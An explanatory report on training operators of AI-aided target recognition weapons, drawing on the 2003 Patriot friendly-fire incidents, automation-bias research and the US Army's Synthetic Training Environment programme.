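# Simulators and synthetic environments for training the operators of learned weapon systems

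## Learned weapon systems, their operators and the simulators that train them

A learned weapon system is a weapon, or a targeting aid feeding one, that uses a model trained on data to detect, classify or track targets. Its recognition model labels objects in the sensor data, for example as "tank", "truck" or nothing of interest. Armies usually call this function aided target recognition, or automatic target recognition where the software does more of the work. The operator supervises the system and can accept, question or stop an engagement. A training simulator puts the operator at a real or copied console and feeds it an artificial battlefield, so that they can practise situations too rare or dangerous to stage outdoors. Armies also link simulators with real units and computer-generated forces, as the US Army is doing in its Synthetic Training Environment programme.

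Automatic target recognition is already routine in the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, although no country has yet fielded a weapon that navigates, finds, identifies and strikes entirely by itself. The US Army is at an earlier stage. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes Army researchers working to add the function to small drones so that squads can find targets faster. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the manufacturer BAE Systems would soon show a version on Bradley fighting vehicles.

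### One engagement, from sensor to shot

Suppose a squad sends a small drone over a tree line at dusk to look for enemy armour. Its infrared camera produces a stream of frames, each a grid of numbers recording how warm every point in the scene appears.

The recognition model processes each frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. People tend to read the score as the probability that the label is right, but it may not be. Software discards the boxes that score below a threshold that engineers set. Raising the threshold reduces the number of false boxes on the screen but leaves more real targets unmarked.

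The operator's display typically shows the remaining boxes as coloured rectangles over the video. One is labelled "tank". The operator has perhaps twenty seconds to look at the shape inside the rectangle, check the map for friendly units, or ask on the radio whether anyone has a vehicle there. If they accept the label, the system turns the object's position into a fire order, and a gun crew or a munition carries out the attack. Depending on the weapon, the operator may still have a little time to call it off.

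If the model has mistaken a bus for a tank, the rectangle on the screen looks just as it would around a tank.

### Why a person watches the machine

Engineering psychologists call this arrangement supervisory control. The machine does the task, and a person monitors it and steps in when it goes wrong. Knowing when to step in is difficult. A dead camera sets off a fault warning, but a recognition model that labels a bus a tank sets off none, because it is running as built. A low confidence score may hint at a problem, but models also give high scores to wrong labels. The model works only from the image, so the check has to come from outside it. The operator may know, for example, that the village has a bus depot or that a friendly convoy is due on that road.

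US policy also relies on the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires displays that "trained operators" can readily understand, and training for each system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who reads the directive as always keeping a human operator in the loop. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says no such requirement exists, and the directive's text supports him. It even exempts from senior review some weapons that select and engage their own targets under supervision, such as those defending a base against a saturation attack. The distinction matters for training because some operators must approve an engagement before it happens, while others supervise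 the weapon and must intervene in time to stop one.

The same official said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The policy's wording may change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that.

The psychologist John Hawley took part in the US Army's study of the 2003 incidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes his later conclusion that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervisory control.

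### How supervision fails

An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the model fails to detect a rocket launcher under camouflage netting, so no rectangle appears, and the operator flies past a shape they would have noticed on their own. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the machine, as when the operator fires on the bus.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats both as forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. A gunner who can see a red cross on the roof but still goes by the label "enemy truck" shows this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same two errors in aviation and other monitoring work, and says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.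 Complacency is a related problem of attention. For example, an operator who is busy on the radio stops checking the rectangles because they have been right all week.

A review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If that is true without exception, there would be little point in building simulators to cure it.

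This finding may not fully hold. The review is from 2010 and covers older kinds of automation. Practice on a machine that is nearly always right also gives people little reason to check it. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported more automation bias with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Practice on a machine that is made to fail often might have a different effect, and experiments with scripted failures test this.

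The opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is to reject good machine advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse".

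Calibrated reliance lies between trusting the machine too much and trusting it too little. It means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator might, for example, accept the model's tank labels in open desert at noon but check every label near a village at dusk. General suspicion does not achieve this, since an operator who doubts everything will also reject correct warnings.

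There is some evidence on how future officers and civilians respond to bad advice from an AI. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, classify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. The cadets then received advice, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. On the easier pictures with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, against 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, so the chance of giving in to bad advice was higher, at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public after adjustment for differences between the groups.

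The paper also counts correct advice as rejected in 44.4% of the cadets' trials. This figure is hard to use because the number of trials behind it suggests that it includes cadets who had the right answer from the start and so had nothing to change. The study also doesn't show that training caused the cadets' better performance, because the researchers compared two existing groups and trained neither. It could not measure omission errors because cadets always received advice just before they could revise an answer.

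### Why a learned model is harder to teach than a written rule

Older automated weapons classify targets using rules written by engineers. For example, a rule might count any object that exceeds a set speed and dive angle as a missile. An instructor can read this rule and predict that it will misclassify a friendly jet in a fast, steep dive. Written rules give instructors a starting point, but rule-based systems still surprise their crews, as the Patriot batteries did in 2003, because failures in several parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw.

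Engineers train a recognition model by showing it labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels match theirs, so its errors depend on which pictures they used. In an exercise in late 2025, the US Army's 4th Infantry Division tried out target recognition in a new command system. According to iHLS's *AI-Aided Target Recognition Tested for Next-Gen Command Prototype*, the models learned to recognise "hulks", the derelict vehicles that stand on the range. The system identified the hulks as tanks and generated fire orders against them. That suited the exercise, but on a battlefield a model trained this way might well mark burnt-out wrecks as live targets, or do worse on a tank with a hot engine than on a cold one. The specification would not show whether the model makes these errors, because "detects tanks" covers all these cases.

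More data would help, but it is scarce. In *Human Agent Interaction for Intelligent Squad Weapon*, an Army presentation, Tweedell (2022) describes relevant, labelled military data as "extremely difficult" to obtain. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher quoted by Brookings, argues that the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build and check a system. If he is right, every fielded model will be used in conditions where nobody knows how it behaves, and instructors cannot identify those conditions for a syllabus by reading documents.

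The errors also change when engineers retrain the model, and retraining can be quick. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports that the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said his people had spent the previous week training the models that now picked out tanks. A new version may fix an old weakness and introduce another. Updating the software does not change operators' habits, so an operator who learned in spring to distrust the labels over snow could by autumn be checking the wrong ones. The Department of Defense directive calls for further testing when a system changes, and for a new senior review of some weapons when their algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones.

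### Putting the model into the simulator

Anyone who builds a simulator for these operators has to decide where the labels on the screen come from.

The exercise designer can script the simulated machine's errors to occur at chosen moments, for example by having a rectangle marked "tank" appear around a bus at minute twelve. This is called scripted failure injection. It is cheap and needs no access to the fielded software. It can show how an operator reacts to a particular error, but not whether the real model would ever make that error.

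Alternatively, software can generate errors at random, at rates that engineers have measured in tests. This requires a test campaign, and it can show an operator how often the machine is wrong but not in which circumstances. Researchers at the US Army's Soldier Center and Tufts University used random errors in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), though they chose the error rate themselves. Forty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded a checkpoint and used an approaching soldier's camouflage to decide whether to shoot him or let him pass. In two of three rounds, a simulated target-recognition aid highlighted him in yellow. It also had a one-in-three chance of highlighting each civilian, so three or four false highlights were usually in view.

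The aid highlighted the approaching soldier every time. That was reasonable for testing display designs, which was the purpose, and the style of the highlight made little difference to performance. In training it would have been a flaw, because nobody could have learned what it is like when the aid misses an approaching soldier.

More generally, random errors don't reflect the conditions in which a model fails. Suppose a model mislabels 2% of vehicles in tests, a tenth of the vehicles are in smoke, and all the errors occur there. Its error rate is then 20% in smoke and zero elsewhere. A simulator that applies a 2% error rate everywhere will teach operators to trust the model too much in smoke and too little in clear air.

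The most demanding design, model in the loop, runs the fielded recognition model on simulated sensor data. It requires access to that model, computers to run it and convincing rendered imagery (sensor pictures computed from a model of the scene, the atmosphere and the sensor). It can reveal errors that no designer thought of, but some of those errors may come from the rendering, and some errors that occur in the field may not appear in simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a model or a person behaves in simulation and in the field. For example, the gap is large if a model finds every tank in a rendered desert but misses half of them in real dust.

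The gap can be hard to notice in a simulator. Breaking Defense reported, for example, that BAE uses its own simulation engine, VBS4, to make training images for its Bradley model. A model trained on images from one engine may perform better on other images from that engine than on images from a real camera. A simulator built on the same engine could therefore make the model look more reliable to operators than it is in their vehicle.

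Simulators can also cause negative training, which teaches operators a response that is wrong or harmful on the real system. If the false rectangles in a simulator always flicker, crews will learn to trust the steady ones, and in the field they may fire on a bus inside a steady rectangle with more confidence than a crew that had never trained. The central question about these simulators is therefore whether they can reproduce the conditions in which the real model fails. If they cannot, training may leave operators falsely confident that they will catch the model's mistakes.

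## The Patriot crews of 2003, who were trained to trust the machine

The US Army's Patriot missile crews went into the 2003 invasion of Iraq with this kind of false confidence. The Army had fielded the Patriot in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to stop ballistic missiles. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, after the system indicated incoming enemy missiles. Later inquiries closely examined how the Army had trained the crews.

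Engineers wrote the Patriot's classification rules, so it was not a learned weapon system. According to FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*, the computer sorted objects into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It used their speed, trajectory and altitude, and whether they answered an electronic identification signal. But the crews were in much the same position as a drone operator looking at a rectangle marked "tank". They had a symbol on a screen, little time, and few other sources to check it against.

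### The automatic mode

A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. When the Patriot entered service, the Army advised against using the automatic mode.

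That changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people can't manage each step of a ballistic missile engagement in the time available. By Hawley's account, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. Hawley had argued for caution in a 1992 working paper, to no effect. After the 2003 shootdowns, a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

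### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry and describes what happened to the second aircraft.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system sent the identification signal and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed, and hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

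The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on the ones Iraq was known to have. A Tornado starting its descent fitted them. The aircraft failed to answer because its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and nothing in the cockpit warned its crew. The board thought that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

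It is uncertain how long the crew could have waited. The British board put the time for the decision at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two may measure different intervals, but neither source explains its figure. Anyone rebuilding the incident in a simulator would have to choose between them, and the choice determines whether a crew might have time to raise another unit on the radio or can do little except accept or reject the symbol.

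An investigation by US Central Command, which ran the war, similarly found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before firing, but the system would fire as soon as someone made a launcher ready.

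On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. At the battalion command post, the tactical director, who was in charge of the air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker, which takes over near the target, found White's aircraft.

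Central Command's public summary gives a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command post each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command post then ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how the mistake arose.

The two versions can't both be right about the order, and they suggest different gaps in training. If Hawley is right, the tactical director either didn't know what his order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure, and practice combining standby and automatic might have helped. If the summary is right, operators treated several reports as independent confirmation when all of them may have shared the same error. Anyone supervising two drones that run the same recognition model would face that second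 problem, since both may mislabel the same bus. Hawley's version explains the mechanism in more detail, but he published it nearly fourteen years later, and in 2007 he had described the F/A-18 as "misclassified".

The inquiries also differed over blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because it relied on hindsight, and argued that both crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation had found breaches of standard launch procedure, but gave no details. That finding is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view. Central Command announced that nobody would face discipline.

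### Two engagements out of eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were friendly fire. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, so the figure is only a rough guide to what would happen in another war.

It also isn't the rate at which the system misidentified aircraft. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary and reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Two shootdowns in that many sorties is about one in 20,000. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1, and at that ratio even a very rare error can account for a large share of the missiles the Patriot fires. If half as many friendly aircraft had flown and Iraq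 had launched the same nine missiles, the expected result would have been one friendly aircraft in ten engagements.

A crew needs to know how often a missile symbol marks a friendly aircraft, which depends on the air traffic as well as the software. In a training scenario with twelve missiles and three friendly aircraft, crews get plenty of practice at engaging, but they also learn that a missile symbol nearly always means a missile, which wasn't true in Iraq.

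### What the crews had practised

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out why this had happened. He described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom and one minute of panic, and wrote, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

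They found that operational tests had already shown that the Patriot misclassified objects. Hawley reports that developers never fully fixed the problem and that the people who wrote the training weren't told about it. The Patriot community taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Ministry of Defence summary describes the crews' training in nearly the same terms. It adds that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but that its training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

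The Army's board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of "high-level judgment". It considered the Patriot "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares (2007) explain in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that this standard was the Army's entry-level certificate for crews. Specialists they interviewed compared it to a learner's permit. A certified crew could handle an air battle in which everything was what it appeared to be. Crews and commanders took the certificate as proof of readiness for combat, so passing the drills could make them overconfident.

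Crews were taught to trust the system because an operator who stops to question every track in a heavy missile attack may let a missile through. The Defense Science Board accepted that such an attack would require a largely automatic system and operators who trust it, but said this way of operating suited Iraq badly, where there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley also warns against crews that trust the automation too little. A Patriot crew with calibrated reliance would have accepted the computer's labels during a barrage but checked a lone track on a route that friendly aircraft used to return to base.

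The full Defense Science Board report is classified, but *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes its main recommendation on training, which was to use simulations with "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley and his colleagues agreed, but thought that adding the events of 2003 to the exercises would not be enough, because those events were examples of a larger class and the next surprise would probably look different. Crews also begin to recognise a scenario after about three uses and then play to beat it. Citing the engineer Jens Rasmussen, the paper adds that nobody can simulate a fault that is still unknown.

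The Tornado's case did not involve that kind of unknown, though. Testers knew that the system misclassified objects, and the Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises. An instructor who knew both facts could have written a scenario in which a friendly jet with a dead transponder descends towards the battery and appears as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot's simulator would have needed only to show a false symbol at the right moment, without better graphics or a more exact model of the radar. A false ballistic missile track would have been just as easy to show, although it was much harder to predict when interference would cause one.

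### Training times

Crews also had little time to learn. Hawley and colleagues compared the training of US Patriot operators with that of Israeli Patriot officers and American controllers who direct air traffic between airports.

| Role | Time to qualify | How people spent it |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | about 8 months | 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
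| US enlisted Patriot operator | about 9 months | a 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | at least 31 months | about 15 months of courses and at least 16 months in a unit |
| US air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then an apprenticeship of 2 to 3 years |

The American Patriot figures are estimates from conversations with specialists. All the figures are in calendar months, not hours at a console, and the Israeli total includes general officer training. The comparison doesn't show that longer training prevents friendly fire, since it includes no accident rates and the three jobs differ. The researchers did not claim that Israel or the air traffic service had found the right length of training, but they cited research suggesting that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or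 about two years of full-time work, to reach the lowest level of expertise in a complex job. An American officer could be responsible for a Patriot battery's engagements after a third of that time.

How trainees spent their months of training probably matters as much as how many months they had. Air traffic trainees at the academy worked on simulators with about two instructors each, one coaching and one checking particular skills. Israeli officers did their on-the-job training in simulation, took regular practical exams after qualifying, and automatically lost their alert status if they failed one. Hawley and colleagues thought Patriot training in US units was often more like free play. In those sessions, crews ran through a scenario without close supervision or much feedback, so an operator who wrongly accepted a label might never find out.

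### What changed and what didn't

The Air Force first responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this largely took the Patriot out of the war, though there turned out to be no more missiles to stop. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

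Engineers later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, but an operator must explicitly agree to each engagement, so an order to get ready no longer fires a missile. The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to query the system about its classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that the system could be wrong.

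Problems with the new training soon appeared. Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, a unit prepared for and ran a user test of software meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley's team watched the preparation. The unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not reach their performance goals. During the test, friendly-fire engagements and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reached a similar conclusion about a later version.

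This test can't show whether training with surprises works, because the crews had not mastered the basics, which Hawley and his colleagues regard as the foundation for anything harder. Experiments that expose operators to machine failures are a better guide. The laboratory and the Army's air defence school staged a small demonstration of their preferred method, with separate training equipment, expert instructors and constant feedback. Hawley says the results were positive but gives no figures. Units could then buy the equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered more important.

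By 2017 the Army still had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, and operators still moved on before they became fully proficient. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests, particularly when events went "off-script" and crews met situations they had not seen or trained for. He gives no counts, so one cannot tell whether the problem had become rarer. But the pattern is what one would expect if crews had learned to recognise the failures of 2003 but not failures in general.

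Similar accidents have happened with other air defences. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (Defense Aerospace, 2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation. *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* (TWZ) attributes the incident to several factors and notes that the carrier group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier and had just come under attack. Three American F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026, but that may not be a similar case, because early reports cited in *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (New Lines Magazine) disagreed over whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot was responsible.

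### How much of the blame belongs to training

Training was one of many causes. The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight groups of contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the classification rules, the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and the missing identification reply, but doesn't rank them. The evidence is strongest for the missing reply. The British board concluded that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented both the classification and the engagement, even with the same crew and training. A better-trained crew would still have had to wait while a missile appeared to be flying at its own radar, and the board said only that the system would "probably" have corrected itself if the crew had waited.

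For the F/A-18, the design of the controls may have mattered more. If Hawley's account is correct, the man who gave the order meant only to prepare the system, but the order caused it to fire. Instructors can teach people to remember this trap, but some will forget it under stress, and Weapon Safe removes it. The Defense Science Board likewise listed the identification system and poor links between air defence units as its first two shortfalls, and the Patriot's automatic operation, including the trust the Army had taught, as its third.

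Much of the detailed evidence against the training comes from Hawley, who had warned about the problem in 1992 and had a professional interest in better training, but the British board, the Army board and the Defense Science Board also criticised it. Hawley himself traces the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, testers and commanders had made years earlier. It seems that better training would have given both crews a chance to stop, but would not have made them likely to do so.

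The other causes also affect what a simulator has to include. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. It also hadn't loaded one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. If the Army had trained that crew on a simulator that reproduced the classification error perfectly but had every radio working, the crew would have learned to doubt the symbol and call headquarters for a fuller picture of the airspace. In Kuwait, it could have got that picture from headquarters only through the neighbouring battery's radio.

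## Combining live, virtual and constructive training in the US Army's Synthetic Training Environment

A Patriot trainer built for a single crew would have given that crew no one to talk to by radio. Armies combine three kinds of training so that crews can practise with neighbouring units and headquarters. In live training, real people use real equipment but fire simulated shots. In virtual training, real people operate simulators. In constructive training, a commander or exercise controller directs units of computer-generated forces. An exercise that joins all three is called live, virtual and constructive (LVC).

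### How the three share one battlefield

According to *Reality Check* (Marino, 2025), crews of the US Army's prototype mortars can engage live soldiers wearing instruments, soldiers in simulators and computer-generated forces. A forward observer, who finds targets for the mortar and calls for fire, wears a virtual-reality headset that shows all these forces on a three-dimensional map.

Combining live, virtual and constructive training requires every participant to have the same terrain. If a ridge is ten metres lower in an observer's headset than on the ground, the observer may call fire on a vehicle that the real ridge hides.

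The computers also have to show each vehicle and soldier in the same place. Each simulator regularly sends a short message for every vehicle or soldier it controls, giving its type, side, position, direction and speed. Instruments on live soldiers and vehicles report their positions. Between messages, the other computers estimate movement, so a truck travelling at 15 metres per second appears 30 metres further on two seconds after its last report. Two long-established standards cover these exchanges. Distributed Interactive Simulation fixes the format of the messages, and the High Level Architecture lets each simulation subscribe to the data it needs. The U.S. Army's *Synthetic Training Environment (STE) Virtual Collective Training Software (VCTS) Solution* (2026), a request for information from industry, asks about both standards.

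When the mortar crew fires, a computer calculates where the round would land and sends out that location too. The simulator of a virtual tank then works out its own damage, and a live soldier's equipment alerts them to a hit. Another computer stores all the messages with their times so that instructors can replay the fight in an after-action review.

Each message normally gives an object's true type. If a drone simulator takes its labels directly from these messages, it will always label a bus as a bus. The operator will see recognition errors only if something between the message and the screen produces them, such as a script, a set error rate or a recognition model running on rendered images. An exercise can therefore connect thousands of soldiers and vehicles and still simulate a recognition model with no errors.

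The after-action record has a similar gap. It shows what was on the battlefield and who fired at it, but not what the operator saw, unless someone also stores the model's labels, its scores and the operator's responses. With that data, an instructor could compare the labels from a live exercise with the vehicle positions recorded by the instruments, and identify which labels were wrong and which the operator accepted.

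### What each kind of training offers the operator

Only live training puts the real sensor in front of real objects, so the fielded model can make its own errors in real dust and rain. The Army can now arrange some live training quickly. *CPE ST3 Redefining Risk and Innovation Through Its People* (Marino, 2026) describes an official who brought 60 instrumented drones into a large exercise in Europe less than 90 days after the first request. The article does not mention whether any carried a recognition model.

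The real objects may be the wrong ones, though, because armies often disguise their own vehicles as enemy ones for exercises. A PEO STRI (2025) briefing lists several such projects. (PEO STRI was the Army's office for buying simulators and other training equipment.) A disguise that convinces a soldier with binoculars may have the wrong heat pattern for a model trained on infrared images. Operators would then learn about errors that the disguise caused, much as the 4th Infantry Division's models learned to find the hulks on its range. A real camera also can't record a virtual tank, so a live drone's model can't detect one unless software first draws it into the video.

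Virtual training lets an instructor show an operator the same bus at dusk twenty times, from different angles and with different radio traffic, without hiring a bus. But what the operator learns about the real model still depends on where the labels come from.

Constructive simulation can add many vehicles to an exercise, which changes the share of a model's labels that are false. Suppose a model detects 90% of tanks and also labels 2% of trucks "tank". In an exercise with ten tanks and ten trucks, it will on average label nine tanks correctly and 0.2 trucks wrongly, so about 2% of its "tank" labels will be false. If a constructive simulation adds traffic until there are 1,000 trucks, the model will produce about 20 false labels and nine true ones, so 69% will be false. The Patriot crews faced this problem in Iraq, but their training had not included it.

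A constructive simulation tracks those 1,000 trucks as data, so it has no pictures for a model to misclassify. Mislabeling 2% of the trucks at random is an easy substitute, but it again leaves out the conditions that cause the real errors.

### What the Army planned in 2017

The Army began developing the Synthetic Training Environment (STE) in 2017. It aimed for a first usable version by 2021 and the full system by 2023 (Marino, 2025). In September 2023 an official warned that the Army could not field the whole system at once (Cavallaro, 2023, in *Next-Gen Training*). By June 2026 the Army was describing the parts as "independent or partially integrated" in its request to industry.

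| Component | Kind of training | Job |
|---|---|---|
| One World Terrain | all | provides a three-dimensional map of the world for the other components |
| Training Simulation Software and Training Management Tool | mainly virtual | run the collective trainers and help instructors plan and review exercises |
| Reconfigurable Virtual Collective Trainer | virtual | provides transportable cockpits and crew stations for helicopters and ground vehicles |
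| Soldier Virtual Trainer | virtual | teaches individuals and crews to shoot, call for fire and decide when to use force |
| Next Generation Constructive | constructive | generates large forces to train the staffs of brigades and higher headquarters |
| Live Training Systems | live | simulate weapons and their effects in the field |

HigherGov's *Synthetic Training Environment Refinement & Prototyping*, a summary of the programme's main research budget, lists about $1.03 billion from 2018 to 2025. Yearly funding peaked at $236 million in 2023 and then fell by half. For 2026 the Army requested $241 million, more than twice the 2025 figure. These sums cover development and prototypes but exclude purchases of finished trainers.

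### Virtual trainers

The virtual side has had the most visible trouble. According to the June 2026 request, past development showed that the software needed to be more stable, handle more simulated vehicles and soldiers, and integrate new equipment such as drones faster. The Army had planned to invite proposals for the next version of the software in early 2025. The U.S. Army's *Synthetic Training Environment (STE) Virtual Software (VSW)* (2026), apparently the same requirement under another name, came out as a draft on 27 August 2026. It divides the work into five parts totaling about $250 million, with responses due on 28 September. The Army's 2025 schedule had called for a signed contract by the end of that month.

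The collective trainers have reached 13 sites. The Army chose Cole Engineering Services from 11 bidders to build the prototype, in a deal worth up to $81 million, as Defense Daily reported in *Army Awards Prototype Deal For Synthetic Training Environment's Simulators*. PEO STRI planned in 2025 to accredit the new trainers and then retire two older simulator families, one for helicopter crews and one for armoured vehicles.

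In 2026 the Army's aviation school and its training command asked an Army laboratory to redesign the simulation for the Apache attack helicopter because of "outstanding concerns" (Skelley, 2026, *Lab integrates collective trainer architecture in rapid prototype success*). The laboratory did this in 90 days, using commercial products. One of the pilots who tried the result in July called it "40,000 times better", probably as a criticism of the old simulation.

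Skelley's list of planned improvements includes better rendering of the sensor view alongside the view out of the window, better weapon and sensor capabilities, and simulated drones. An Apache crew finds many of its targets through sensors, so a trainer with an unfinished sensor view would be poorly suited to running a recognition model. The list also includes realistic radio, because the prototype used "hot mics", which are always open. Open microphones let a crew that doubts the model's label ask anyone about it at any time, which the Patriot crew in Kuwait could not do.

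The Soldier Virtual Trainer has been set back. According to a CPE ST3 (2026) notice, an attempt to replace the Army's ageing marksmanship simulator was "determined unsuccessful", the Army reset the requirement, and Congress ordered an interim replacement. Marwane Bahbaz, the acquisition office's chief technology officer, told Marino in 2026 about a failed effort to modernise virtual training. He did not name the programme, but he may have meant this one or the collective trainer. He said the first version didn't work after about a year, and the second suffered more delays because the requirements were still too rigid.

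Strict requirements may well have slowed the software down, as he says. But a supplier could meet a loose requirement to "integrate drones" with a simulated drone whose labels are always right, which is a problem for anyone who wants simulators to represent recognition errors.

### Constructive forces and game engines

Next Generation Constructive has moved faster. In July 2025 the Army awarded Battle Road Digital a three-year, $40 million contract for the core software, which comes from commercial gaming (CPE ST3, *PEO STRI Awards Contract for Army's Next Generation Constructive Core Simulation Software*, 2025). The Army planned to use it in a large command exercise between October and December 2026. In May 2026, *CPE ST3 Welcomes New Product Manager for Next Generation Constructive* (Ryan, 2026) quoted the new manager calling it "the future" of the Army's constructive training. It trains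 commanders and their staffs, so it would affect a drone operator mainly through the orders and reports the operator receives.

For smaller units, the Army uses an older simulation, One Semi-Automated Forces (OneSAF), which models individual vehicles and soldiers. OneSAF can now supply these simulated forces to a game engine, the software that draws the world in a video game. Halldale's *Game Engines Meet Army Simulation at I/ITSEC* (2026) describes a plugin from Engineering & Computer Simulations that lets projects built in Unreal Engine join a OneSAF network. In a 2025 pilot, the company used the plugin to connect OneSAF with an Army research centre's simulator for autonomous vehicles.

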